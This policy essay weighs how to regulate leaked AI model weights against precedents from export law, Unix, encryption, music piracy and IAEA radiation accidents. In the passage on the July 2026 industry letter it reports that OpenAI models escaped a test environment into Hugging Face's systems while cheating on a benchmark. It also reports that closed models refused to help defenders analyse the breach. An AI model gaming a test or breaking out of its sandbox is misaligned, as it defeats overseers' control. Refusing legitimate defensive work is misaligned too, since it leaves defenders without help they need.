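Even if the file were perfectly secure, a rival could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Distillers often hide this behind networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The company estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Even if that reduction lasts, a distiller may need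 only part of the data it used to collect, and the resulting model may have weak safeguards or none.

Know-how also leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while research ideas exist in documents, chats and people's heads. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $100 million of computing today would take about $12.5 million in two years at the same prices. Guarding the weights therefore gives defenders a few years before others can build an equivalent model, which is worthwhile if they use the time, for instance to fix the software flaws that the model can find.

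### Where export law stops

Governments have tried to keep weights from crossing borders, but their rules tend to stop applying once a model is public. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which introduced the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed permission to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although those from close allies were exempt. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most companies had to comply.

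The framework did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer who was refused the closed model could download the open one instead. If any developer anywhere published a very strong model, the American control would therefore no longer apply to any weaker closed model, regardless of what its owner wanted. Both exemptions were written with deliberate publication in mind, and lawyers could have disputed whether a file posted online by a thief would count as published.

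In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a similar limit. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but it would not cover foreigners' use of one through a website or app. New open-source exports would get a simplified licence, so the government could still influence them before publication.

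These exemptions are sensible, since a customs office can do nothing useful about a file when copies already exist on both sides of the border. They also mean that export control is a form of prevention. It can discourage a company from selling weights to the wrong customer, but it does little once the weights have leaked.

### Amodei's position on publishing weights

For open-weight models, the last chance to prevent a release is the developer's decision to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed open weights in a July 2026 essay, when American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him as calling open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. Amodei said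 Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He instead favoured export controls on powerful AI chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

If nobody can recall a published model, somebody has to check the condition about dangerous capabilities before publication. The check has to cover both how the model behaves on release day and what other people could modify it to do. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors with full access to an open-weight model fine-tune it for harmful purposes and measure the worst result. It also suggests releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it before giving up control.

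When open and closed models take the same tests, the open ones should have to pass by a wider margin. Testers will sometimes miss an ability that users discover a year later. The developer of a closed model can then add a filter or withdraw the model, but neither is possible for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a costly testing rule that slowed open-weight competitors would help its business. Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter arguing that open-weight models support competition and customer control and should not face additional restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because people who run open models need the kind of AI chips it makes. Publication is irreversible whatever the commercial motives on either side, and the letter's argument is strongest for models that would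 pass the tests anyway.

Amodei's condition also helps in deciding which models to guard. If a model would be safe to publish, a leak costs its developer money but does the public little harm. The expensive levels of security should be reserved for models that would not be safe to publish. This would sort weights into something like the IAEA's categories, with the strictest duties for the few most dangerous items.

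### Who looks after the weights when a developer fails

A security team lasts only as long as someone pays for it. Radiation regulators learned this when clinics went bankrupt and left cancer-treatment machines behind. They can require a licensee to arrange money for disposal before it receives a source. The IAEA's code of conduct asks regulators to ensure that holders have arrangements for disused sources, including financial ones where appropriate.

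These requirements can have large gaps. The NRC has long required holders of large quantities of radioactive material to guarantee that they can pay for clean-up, but for sealed cobalt-60 the rule has applied only above 370 TBq, more than twice what a typical cancer-treatment machine holds. A clinic with one machine could go bankrupt with no money set aside for clean-up, even though its source was in the most dangerous category.

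Deleting weights costs almost nothing, so a similar fund for AI would instead pay people to find every copy, guard the servers while the court decides what to do, and confirm the deletion or hand the file to a suitable new owner. The security engineers who could do this work are likely to leave a failing company early, because good ones can easily find other jobs.

Under American bankruptcy law, whoever runs a bankrupt company is supposed to raise money for its creditors, which is a reason to sell a valuable set of weights. One helpful precedent is *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site with contaminated waste oil in breach of state laws protecting the public from identified hazards. But that ruling depended on laws that already existed, and there is no comparable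 general law on the custody of dangerous weights.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot companion company, shows how little the public may learn about the models in such a case. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported. Character.AI said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

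It is unclear whether the sale includes the company's own model weights. The buyer needs a model to keep the service going, but it could use one from an outside supplier. In 2024 Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models. It also licensed its model technology to Google that year, so copies of its older weights may exist outside the bankrupt company. There appears to be no public list of the models and who will hold them.

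The danger here is probably small, since a companion chatbot is a poor tool for hacking or making weapons. With a model like Mythos, the same uncertainty would be alarming. The US government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but those powers do not cover an American buyer with careless security. A licence for the most dangerous models could fill that gap by requiring the developer to name a qualified custodian in advance and pay for the first year of guarding the weights.

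## The case for regulating harmful use and leaving possession alone

Some critics think that model weights will always leak because so many people want them. Alec Muffett (2025), in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, called RAND's advice to developers "great infosec policy" but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. Muffett, who has worked in computing since 1985, compares weights to Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films, all of which others tried to control. Other writers conclude that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and strengthen defences against them, whoever has a copy of the model.

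### Unix, encryption and copied music

The telephone company AT&T owned Unix. Universities ran it, but hardly anyone was supposed to read its source code. Researchers needed the code for their work, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal terms, which Muffett says people largely ignored. Programmers shared copies in private, and owning one brought status. By Muffett's dates, this lasted from about 1975 to about 1995. It ended because Linux, a free system whose code anyone could read, had become good enough to replace Unix.

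Muffett only names the other two cases. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a built-in way for officials to read private messages. Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption. Americans had always been free to own the software within the country, so the restrictions were closer to an export control on weights than to a possession ban.

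Copyright law restricted the copying and sharing of music and films. Napster, which opened in 1999, let people download songs from one another's computers. Record companies shut it down through the courts in 2001, and users moved to systems that had no central company to sue. Copying lost much of its appeal once services such as Spotify offered most recorded music for a small monthly fee. The law is still in force, but its control over copying has weakened.

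### How well the precedents fit

The three cases are good evidence that people will get around a rule about who may have a popular file, but much weaker evidence about whether the rule was worth having. By Muffett's own dates, AT&T's control lasted twenty years, and a delay that long would be very valuable for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic. AI developers are unlikely to get nearly that long. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best closed models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

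The unauthorised copies also did little damage. A student who read the Unix code learned how an operating system works, and any loss fell on AT&T. Someone who copied an album cost the record company at most the price of the album. Encryption is a closer comparison to model weights because officials expected criminals to use it, but it mainly protects its user, while a model that can break into computers is useful for attacking other people. Most holders of a leaked model would be as harmless as the students with Unix printouts, but a few might do harm.

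Muffett writes mostly about competition. He concludes from Unix that companies and countries should give their technology away and stay ahead by innovating faster. That may be sound commercial advice, but RAND wanted to keep weights from people who would misuse them, and the fate of Unix has little bearing on that.

The comparison with encryption may not hold in law either. American courts protected encryption source code partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. If courts agree, a government could restrict weights in ways it could not restrict encryption code.

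Muffett is more persuasive on hardware. He notes that people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs less than two years after the first big leak. The models presumably ran slowly, since each takes up about 336 GB at half a byte per parameter, but the example still weakens MacCarthy's argument about rented servers.

### Conduct instead of code

During the July 2026 debate over Chinese open-weight models, JP Schnapper-Casteras argued in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code". Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and cheap open models benefit many young AI companies.

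The article gives three reasons against a ban. American start-ups rely on open models, and nearly half of the founders who answered a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used them in their products. A ban would also be hard to apply consistently, because it is unclear whether it would cover a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Finally, the American government considered banning strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, but never banned either outright. This last point is weak, because neither ban was tried and so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

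One argument for regulating use rather than possession is that model weights, unlike radioactive sources, are harmless until someone runs them. A source can injure a family that only keeps it in the kitchen, whereas a rule on using weights can in principle cover all the harm they do. Such a rule also applies when a model has been modified, since breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever model the intruder used.

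Congress once narrowed a proposed ban on information into a law about conduct. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan, its first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions.

Schnapper-Casteras would have the government prosecute trade-secret theft and the use of fraudulent accounts, keep advanced chips from prohibited buyers, and decline to buy models it distrusts. Most of these measures target foreign companies that copy American models. They would do little about a stranger who uses leaked weights to rob a bank, and prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law in that case.

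The US Economic Espionage Act already makes it a crime to knowingly possess a stolen trade secret, if the holder means to benefit someone other than the owner and knows the owner will be harmed. An executive who builds a product on leaked weights could be guilty under this law, while a hobbyist who only experiments with them probably would not be. The weights may also lose trade-secret protection once so many people have them that they are no longer secret.

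### The industry letter of July 2026

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter Amodei answered in his July essay, had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, according to the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and practise responding to attacks. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

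An incident that same month supports them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so its staff used open models on their own machines. Developers of closed models could solve this problem by offering verified security teams a less restricted service, so the incident supports giving access to defenders more than it supports giving access to everyone.

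The letter's claim that open models increase competition and cut costs is probably true, but nearly all the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that users of open models could become its main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic build their own chips. Dell sells servers to companies that want to run models themselves. Replit builds its coding service on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Meta and Mistral already publish weights. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it is well placed to judge what defenders need, but it would also profit from selling it to them.

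Microsoft has less reason to prefer one side because it sells closed models and hosts open ones, as The State of AI points out. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are non-profits. OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell closed models and have an obvious reason to want less competition from free ones. Forlini suspects that OpenAI is more worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer.

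The signatories were defending models that developers had chosen to publish. They call unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern, and the letter does not suggest that people should be free to keep stolen weights. Anyone who cites the letter against possession rules for leaked models is relying on its practical point that a file is equally hard to trace whether it was published or leaked.

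### Defences that work whoever has the model

Kapoor and Narayanan call their alternative resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly proposed, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reducing the damage expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Such defences work equally well whether a criminal uses a leaked model, a published one or no AI at all.

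Computer security is the main precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict who could own a computer. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Some of the testing tools could find far more flaws than any person could, and anyone could download them, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had fuller access to the systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites offline.

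The difficulty now is fixing flaws quickly enough. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers were using AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). In October, it set a similarly short deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

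Most organisations are far slower. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Heaton also cites an estimate by the security company Checkmarx that attackers now typically exploit a flaw within two days of its disclosure. If these numbers are even roughly right, a typical organisation is exposed for about six weeks. CISA's directive also does not bind hospitals or small businesses.

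The equivalent in biology is to check orders for synthetic DNA. A user may learn from a model how to build a virus but still needs the genetic material. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify the customer and report suspicious orders. New machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

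Screening can catch some disguised sequences. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

The policy's larger gaps are in its coverage. It exempts privately funded laboratories and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an attacker could order many shorter pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves out machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any.

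The U.S. Senate bill *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The cost would fall on DNA suppliers rather than on these AI companies. But several large suppliers also support legislation, because responsible firms currently lose business to competitors that skip the checks.

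DNA screening is itself a control on possession, because it determines who may receive a dangerous material, much as a licence does for cobalt-60. Somebody will surely try to get past it with false papers, as the Texan buyer did with the dental X-ray certificate. People who would leave possession of weights unregulated therefore still want possession rules for physical things that nobody can copy.

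### When one act is enough

The main objection is that punishment comes too late if a single act could kill a great many people. A penalty deters a calculating offender when

q × F > B,

where q is the chance of conviction, F is how much the offender would suffer from the penalty, and B is what they hope to gain. F has a ceiling, because a court can't punish someone a thousand times more severely for killing a thousand times as many people. An attacker who expects to die may ignore it altogether.

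Laws against harmful use can apply before any harm occurs. In the United States, it is already a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, so the police do not have to wait for its release. But they have to find out about it first, which is hard when one person is working alone.

A possession ban fails if the one dangerous holder keeps a copy. Preventing the leak is an alternative, but Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that it can work for long. She accepts that terrorists will try to use advanced AI and that one success could be catastrophic. But the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly after somebody first achieves it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until regulators had to watch anyone with a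 large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead treat the time before an ability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer", in which governments prepare for attacks they can already foresee. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of weights, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

How much the buffer helps depends on how long each defence takes. A few months would let even an organisation that needs 43 days to fix a flaw do a good deal. The DNA policy came out 15 months after its deadline and will not be fully in force until October 2027. Vaccines may take longer still. In the July essay that Anthropic published, Amodei disputes the letter's suggestion that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while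 the defence took years.

Resilience therefore works much better against hacking than against engineered disease. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested little in it so far, and blame a political system in which restricting a few companies is easier than coordinating many agencies. Toner admits that the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years.

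## Do the people who end up holding it know what they have?

Possession bans, warning labels and amnesties are meant to influence a holder's decisions, so they work only if the holder knows, or can learn, what the object is. The best evidence on who ends up with lost radioactive sources comes from the IAEA's accident investigations. In the four accidents below, nobody who opened or kept a source knew it was radioactive.

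### Goiânia, 1987

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private cancer clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. Around the end of 1985 it moved to new premises, taking a cobalt-60 treatment machine and leaving a caesium-137 machine behind. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reports that ownership of the clinic's contents was in dispute, and that Brazil's nuclear regulator did not receive the notice the licence required. Demolition crews knocked down most of the building but left the treatment rooms standing, and vagrants apparently used them. The caesium machine stayed there for nearly two years.

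The source contained 93 grams of caesium chloride, a highly soluble salt, with an activity of 50.9 TBq. Someone standing a metre from the bare source would have received about 4.6 grays an hour. The gray measures the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The four people who died had estimated doses of roughly 4.5 to 6 grays, so an hour at that distance could have been fatal.

In September 1987 a local man heard rumours that the clinic had left valuable equipment behind. Between 10 and 13 September he and a friend took the machine apart with simple tools. They put the part that held the source, which had a shiny steel casing, in a wheelbarrow and took it to his house half a kilometre away. Both men were vomiting by 13 September and blamed something they had eaten. The friend's hand swelled up the next day. On 15 September he sought medical help and was diagnosed with an allergic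 reaction to bad food.

The first man kept working on the assembly under a mango tree in his garden. He pushed a screwdriver through the capsule's window, which was one millimetre thick, and scooped out some of the powder. He thought it might be gunpowder and tried to light it. On 18 September he sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard.

That night the manager noticed a blue glow from the capsule. He thought the powder was pretty and might be valuable, like a gemstone, or even supernatural, so he took the capsule into his house. Over the next three days neighbours and relatives came to see it. On 21 September a friend of his dug out fragments the size of rice grains, gave some to a brother and took the rest home. The manager gave fragments to his own family. Several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

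The manager's wife fell ill, and a hospital told her that she too was reacting to something she had eaten. Her mother nursed her for two days, then carried contamination home. Between 22 and 24 September two junkyard employees worked on the assembly to extract the lead, and both later died. On 24 September the manager's brother took some fragments home and put them on the table. His six-year-old daughter handled them while she ate and also died.

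Meanwhile the scrap trade carried on as usual. On 25 September the manager sold the lead and the remains of the source assembly to another junkyard. The next day two people went back to the clinic and took the rest of the machine, including a shielding container weighing about 300 kilograms.

By 28 September the manager's wife was convinced the powder was making everyone ill. She and one of her husband's employees collected the remains from the other junkyard in a bag and took them by bus to the city's public health department. The employee carried the bag on his shoulder, which gave him a radiation burn. She told a doctor at the department that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on his desk for some time, then moved it to a chair in the courtyard.

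Several of the sick had by then reached the Tropical Diseases Hospital, where staff thought they had a tropical disease. On the same day, one of the hospital's doctors began to suspect that their skin injuries came from radiation. He and his colleagues arranged for a medical physicist who was visiting the city to examine the bag. On the morning of 29 September the physicist borrowed a radiation meter and confirmed the suspicion. He reached the health department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

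The accident killed four people, including the manager's wife. Twenty people needed hospital treatment. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. Clean-up crews demolished seven houses and filled a storage site with 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA blames this volume on very strict clean-up limits set under political and public pressure.

The IAEA thinks the glow significantly affected the course of the accident. People shared the caesium because it was beautiful, and it spread wherever they took it because it crumbled and dissolved. A very similar accident with cobalt-60 in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983 caused little contamination and no deaths.

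### Three later accidents

The holders in Goiânia had little to warn them, but those in Istanbul had the trefoil, the international radiation symbol of three blades around a small circle. In 1993 a Turkish company packed three used cobalt-60 sources to send back to the United States, but kept them instead. It later moved two of the packages to Istanbul, where they ended up in an unlocked building next to its warehouse. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Istanbul* (2000), new owners bought the building in November 1998 and sold both packages to two brothers as scrap for about $30. The brothers did not realise that the packages were dangerous, despite the trefoils.

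The family broke the containers open in December, and by the afternoon of the 13th several people were vomiting. A local clinic diagnosed food poisoning or lead poisoning. At some point the family buried the lead shields, the only part that would have protected them, probably because they thought the lead was a health hazard. On 8 January 1999 a doctor at a larger hospital heard about the lead containers and suspected radiation. A patient's son then mentioned seeing a trefoil radiation symbol on one of the containers. Ten people had acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose to the whole body. All ten survived, although one later lost the end of a finger.

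A year later, much the same thing happened in Samut Prakan, near Bangkok. A company had left three old cancer-treatment machines, which it had no licence for, in a disused car park where local people played football. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002) describes how scrap collectors obtained part of one machine in January 2000. They said they had bought it, but it had reportedly been stolen from the car park. It had a trefoil radiation symbol and a warning label in a language they could not read. On 1 February they took the part to a junkyard, where an employee cut it open with a torch and the cobalt source fell out unnoticed.

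On 12 February the junkyard's owner began to suspect that the metal was making her employees ill. She told the collector to sell the lead somewhere else and asked another man to throw away two small metal cylinders. The cylinders were harmless, and the source was still in her scrap pile. Six days later, hospital doctors compared three patients with very similar symptoms, realised that radiation could be the cause and called the regulator. Three junkyard workers died within two months of the accident.

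The sources in the Georgian case had no clear warning on them. On 2 December 2001, three men from the village of Lia were collecting firewood when they found two heavy metal cylinders on a forest path, surrounded by melted snow. The cylinders were strontium-90 sources of about 1,300 TBq each, from abandoned Soviet generators that turned the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. The men used them as heaters that night. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014) records that two of the men lay with their backs about ten centimetres from the cylinders for an hour or more, and that all three were vomiting within hours.

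One man saw the village doctor two days later but did not mention the "heating device", and the doctor treated him for poisoning. Hospital staff diagnosed radiation sickness on 22 December, after the men's families had gone to the police. One of the men died in 2004. Some details of their account are doubtful. They said they found the cylinders by chance, but according to one interview two of them had carried a cylinder on their backs for several hours, which suggests they may have meant to keep it.

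### What the holders had in common

| Accident | What the holders thought they had | Time from first illness to diagnosis | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia, 1987 | Scrap metal, then a glowing curiosity | About 15 days | 4 |
| Istanbul, 1998–99 | Scrap metal | 26 days | 0 |
| Samut Prakan, 2000 | Scrap metal | 17 days | 3 |
| Lia, 2001 | Heaters | 20 days | 1 |

The holders wanted the metal, the glow or the heat, rather than a radioactive source. Some of them may have known they were taking someone else's property without knowing it was dangerous. In each case the loss came to light because the people nearest the source became ill and doctors eventually worked out why. *Lessons Learned The Hard Way*, an article in the IAEA's magazine, found a "worrying similarity" in the root causes of such accidents. The pattern continued in 2010, when a scrap dealer in New Delhi sought treatment for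 symptoms of radiation sickness and later died. Inspectors searched nearby shops the evening after he sought treatment and eventually recovered six pieces of cobalt-60, according to World Nuclear News' *Orphan sources in Indian scrap market*.

Physics makes the holder the most likely victim. Without shielding, the dose rate at a distance r from a small source is roughly

dose rate = A / r²,

where A is the dose rate at one metre. For the recovery in Georgia, the IAEA used a value of 0.6 sieverts an hour for A (for this kind of radiation, a sievert is the same as a gray). At ten centimetres the rate is 60 sieverts an hour, and at ten metres it is 0.006. A person who sleeps against the source gets 10,000 times the dose rate of somebody across the road.

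Illness was a slow and unreliable warning, though. The first doctors to see patients in Goiânia, Istanbul and Lia all blamed food or some kind of poisoning, because vomiting has many more common causes. Even holders who suspected the object often acted on the wrong part of it, as the family in Istanbul did with the lead and the junkyard owner in Samut Prakan did with the cylinders. Only the junkyard manager's wife in Goiânia took the source itself to the authorities. Illness also gave no warning while the shielding was intact, and the Goiânia machine was out of regulatory control for almost two years before it hurt anyone.

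These accidents are also a biased sample, because the IAEA investigates when people are badly hurt. The Lia cylinders were two of eight similar sources in Georgia, and people had found four of the others near two villages in 1998 and 1999 without anyone receiving a high dose. The last two were still missing when the IAEA published its report in 2014, so somebody may have them and be unharmed.

A thief who knows what a radioactive source is has good reason to leave it in its shield. He will probably not become ill, so doctors won't report him and he won't appear in an accident report. The thefts and false orders in the IAEA's trafficking records show that such people exist, even if they are rare. The accident reports are therefore good evidence about scavengers but poor evidence about deliberate thieves, and people who hold leaked weights mostly resemble the thieves.

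### People who download weights

People have found orphan radioactive sources by accident while looking for firewood, but nobody acquires a large language model that way. To use a leaked one, a person has to find it, download a very large file and set up a machine that can run it, so people who do this usually know what they are getting. For example, those who downloaded Meta's leaked model through BitTorrent in 2023 presumably wanted it because it was Meta's.

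Learning what the object is also makes a radioactive source less valuable to its holder and a leaked model more valuable. The brothers in Istanbul paid about $30 for metal, and they would surely not have wanted it if someone had explained what was inside. A leaked model becomes more attractive to a criminal, a curious student or a security researcher who learns that it is unusually good at finding software flaws.

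The person holding leaked weights is seldom the one who gets hurt. If a criminal uses them to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer. Holders can be harmed too, because files from strangers can carry malicious code and a model without safeguards can give its user dangerous advice. But someone whose download is infected will probably look for a clean copy, and someone who follows bad medical advice may never blame the model.

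A patient with radiation sickness leads investigators to the source because the two have been in the same place. The doctors in Samut Prakan needed to know only where their patients worked. The victim of a cyberattack may never have met the person who has the weights, who may be in another country. Investigators can see what the intruder did but may not be able to tell whether the intruder used a leaked model, a published one or none. Several similar attacks might suggest that a particular model is in use, much as three similar patients suggested radiation, but they would not show who has a copy.

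All four accidents ended because exposed people developed symptoms, but a leaked model would cause none, even in someone who kept it for ten years. A government that waits for copies to turn up on their own, as lost sources eventually tend to, could wait indefinitely.

### Copies whose users do not know the origin

Some people run leaked weights without knowing it. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded Mistral's leaked model to Hugging Face under the name "miqu-1-70b" without saying who had made it. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models, but they could only guess at its origin until the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that it was an old Mistral model.

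Fine-tuning and merging can hide the origin further. Suppose someone trains a leaked model on legal documents, renames it and uploads it with a false description. A small software company then builds it into a product for solicitors. The company has the weights on its server but doesn't know where they came from. A firm that buys a bankrupt company's servers or an employee who takes over a former colleague's project could be in the same position.

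These people have more in common with the scrap dealers of Goiânia. They chose the object for an ordinary purpose and could use something else. If a lawyer told the software company that its model was stolen, the company would probably replace it within weeks, provided a lawful model of similar quality and price was available. But somebody has to tell the company, because the model will keep summarising contracts normally.

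Hobbyists will not necessarily give up a useful file when they learn that it leaked. After Mensch confirmed the leak, users kept merging the Mistral model into new ones and publishing the results. This is weak evidence about how people would respond to a ban, since Mistral did not threaten them and the model was not especially dangerous.

A business may also prefer not to find out where a suspiciously good free model came from, because it might then have to stop using it. The scrap dealers gained nothing from not knowing what they had, and some of them died as a result, but a company that doesn't ask can save money for years.

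No one knows how many holders are unaware that they have a leaked model, and the number probably changes over time. In the first days after a leak, nearly everyone who has the file went looking for it. A year later, after people have renamed the file and merged it with other models several times, a larger share of holders may not know what they have. The people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to be unaware of it, because someone planning an attack will usually choose a tool for what it can do.

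### Warnings, amnesties and penalties

After Istanbul, the IAEA suggested an international review of the trefoil, which had failed to convey the danger, and after Samut Prakan it called for a more intuitive sign. In 2007 the IAEA and the International Organization for Standardization introduced an additional symbol for dangerous sources, a red triangle that shows radiating waves, a skull and a person running away. Manufacturers are meant to put it on the inner housing, where anyone who starts to take the device apart will see it. This placement is sensible because the harm in Goiânia, Istanbul and Samut Prakan began when someone dismantled a device they did not understand.

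A warning like that is nearly useless for model weights. People who know they have leaked weights do not need it, and some would treat it as an advertisement. Others will rarely see it, because a model's description is usually in a separate text file that anyone can delete, and whoever disguises a leaked model will delete it first. The brothers in Istanbul had no reason to disguise what they had, so the trefoil was still there for the patient's son to see.

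A recall notice would help more than a label. The developer or the government could publish the names under which a leaked model is circulating and explain how to check for it. The notice would mainly reach companies with lawyers and engineers, which are also the holders most likely to comply. It should leave out what makes the model dangerous, since otherwise anyone who wants that ability would learn which file to look for.

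Amnesties suit radioactive sources well. People who realise they have one want to be rid of it, and the main obstacles are cost, fear of punishment and not knowing whom to call. In Thailand, the IAEA found that a private company had to pay the regulator to take a disused source, which gives companies a reason to leave sources in a car park instead. When the junkyard owner in Samut Prakan became suspicious of the metal, she passed it on to other people. She might have acted differently if she had known of a free collection service that asked no questions.

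An amnesty for weights cannot work the same way. When the junkyard manager's wife handed over the bag, she no longer had what was in it. Someone who hands in a drive containing leaked weights may have another copy at home, and a promise to delete a file is very hard to check. People who know they have leaked weights also have no burn or sick child to make them want to give the weights up.

An amnesty could help in two narrower cases. The first is a company that discovers a leaked model in its product, which may say nothing because reporting it would reveal months of unlawful use. If the law protected companies that deleted the model and reported it within, say, 30 days, more of them might come forward and say where they got it. The second is a person who sees a leak early. Someone who finds the file on an obscure forum an hour after it appears can help the developer far more than someone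 who reports it a year later. If that person has already downloaded the file to see what it is, a strict possession law gives them a reason to keep quiet, so a reward with immunity would be better.

Penalties for possession would have made no difference in the four accidents, because the people who broke the sources open did not know that any rules applied. But the threat of punishment could have affected the businesses that left the machines in a ruined clinic, an unlocked building and a car park. The IAEA likewise placed responsibility for the Goiânia accident on the people licensed to keep the source secure.

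A possession ban suits leaked weights better than orphan sources in this respect, because most people who hold a leaked model know what it is. A penalty can therefore influence their decision, and a prosecutor may be able to prove knowledge from their searches, messages and download history. The ban would still need to excuse people who did not know, as Britain's law on image generators does. Lawmakers could require any business that runs a large model commercially to keep a record of where it came from, so that companies would not benefit from failing to ask. A hobbyist could not reasonably meet the same duty for a model that dozens of strangers had merged.

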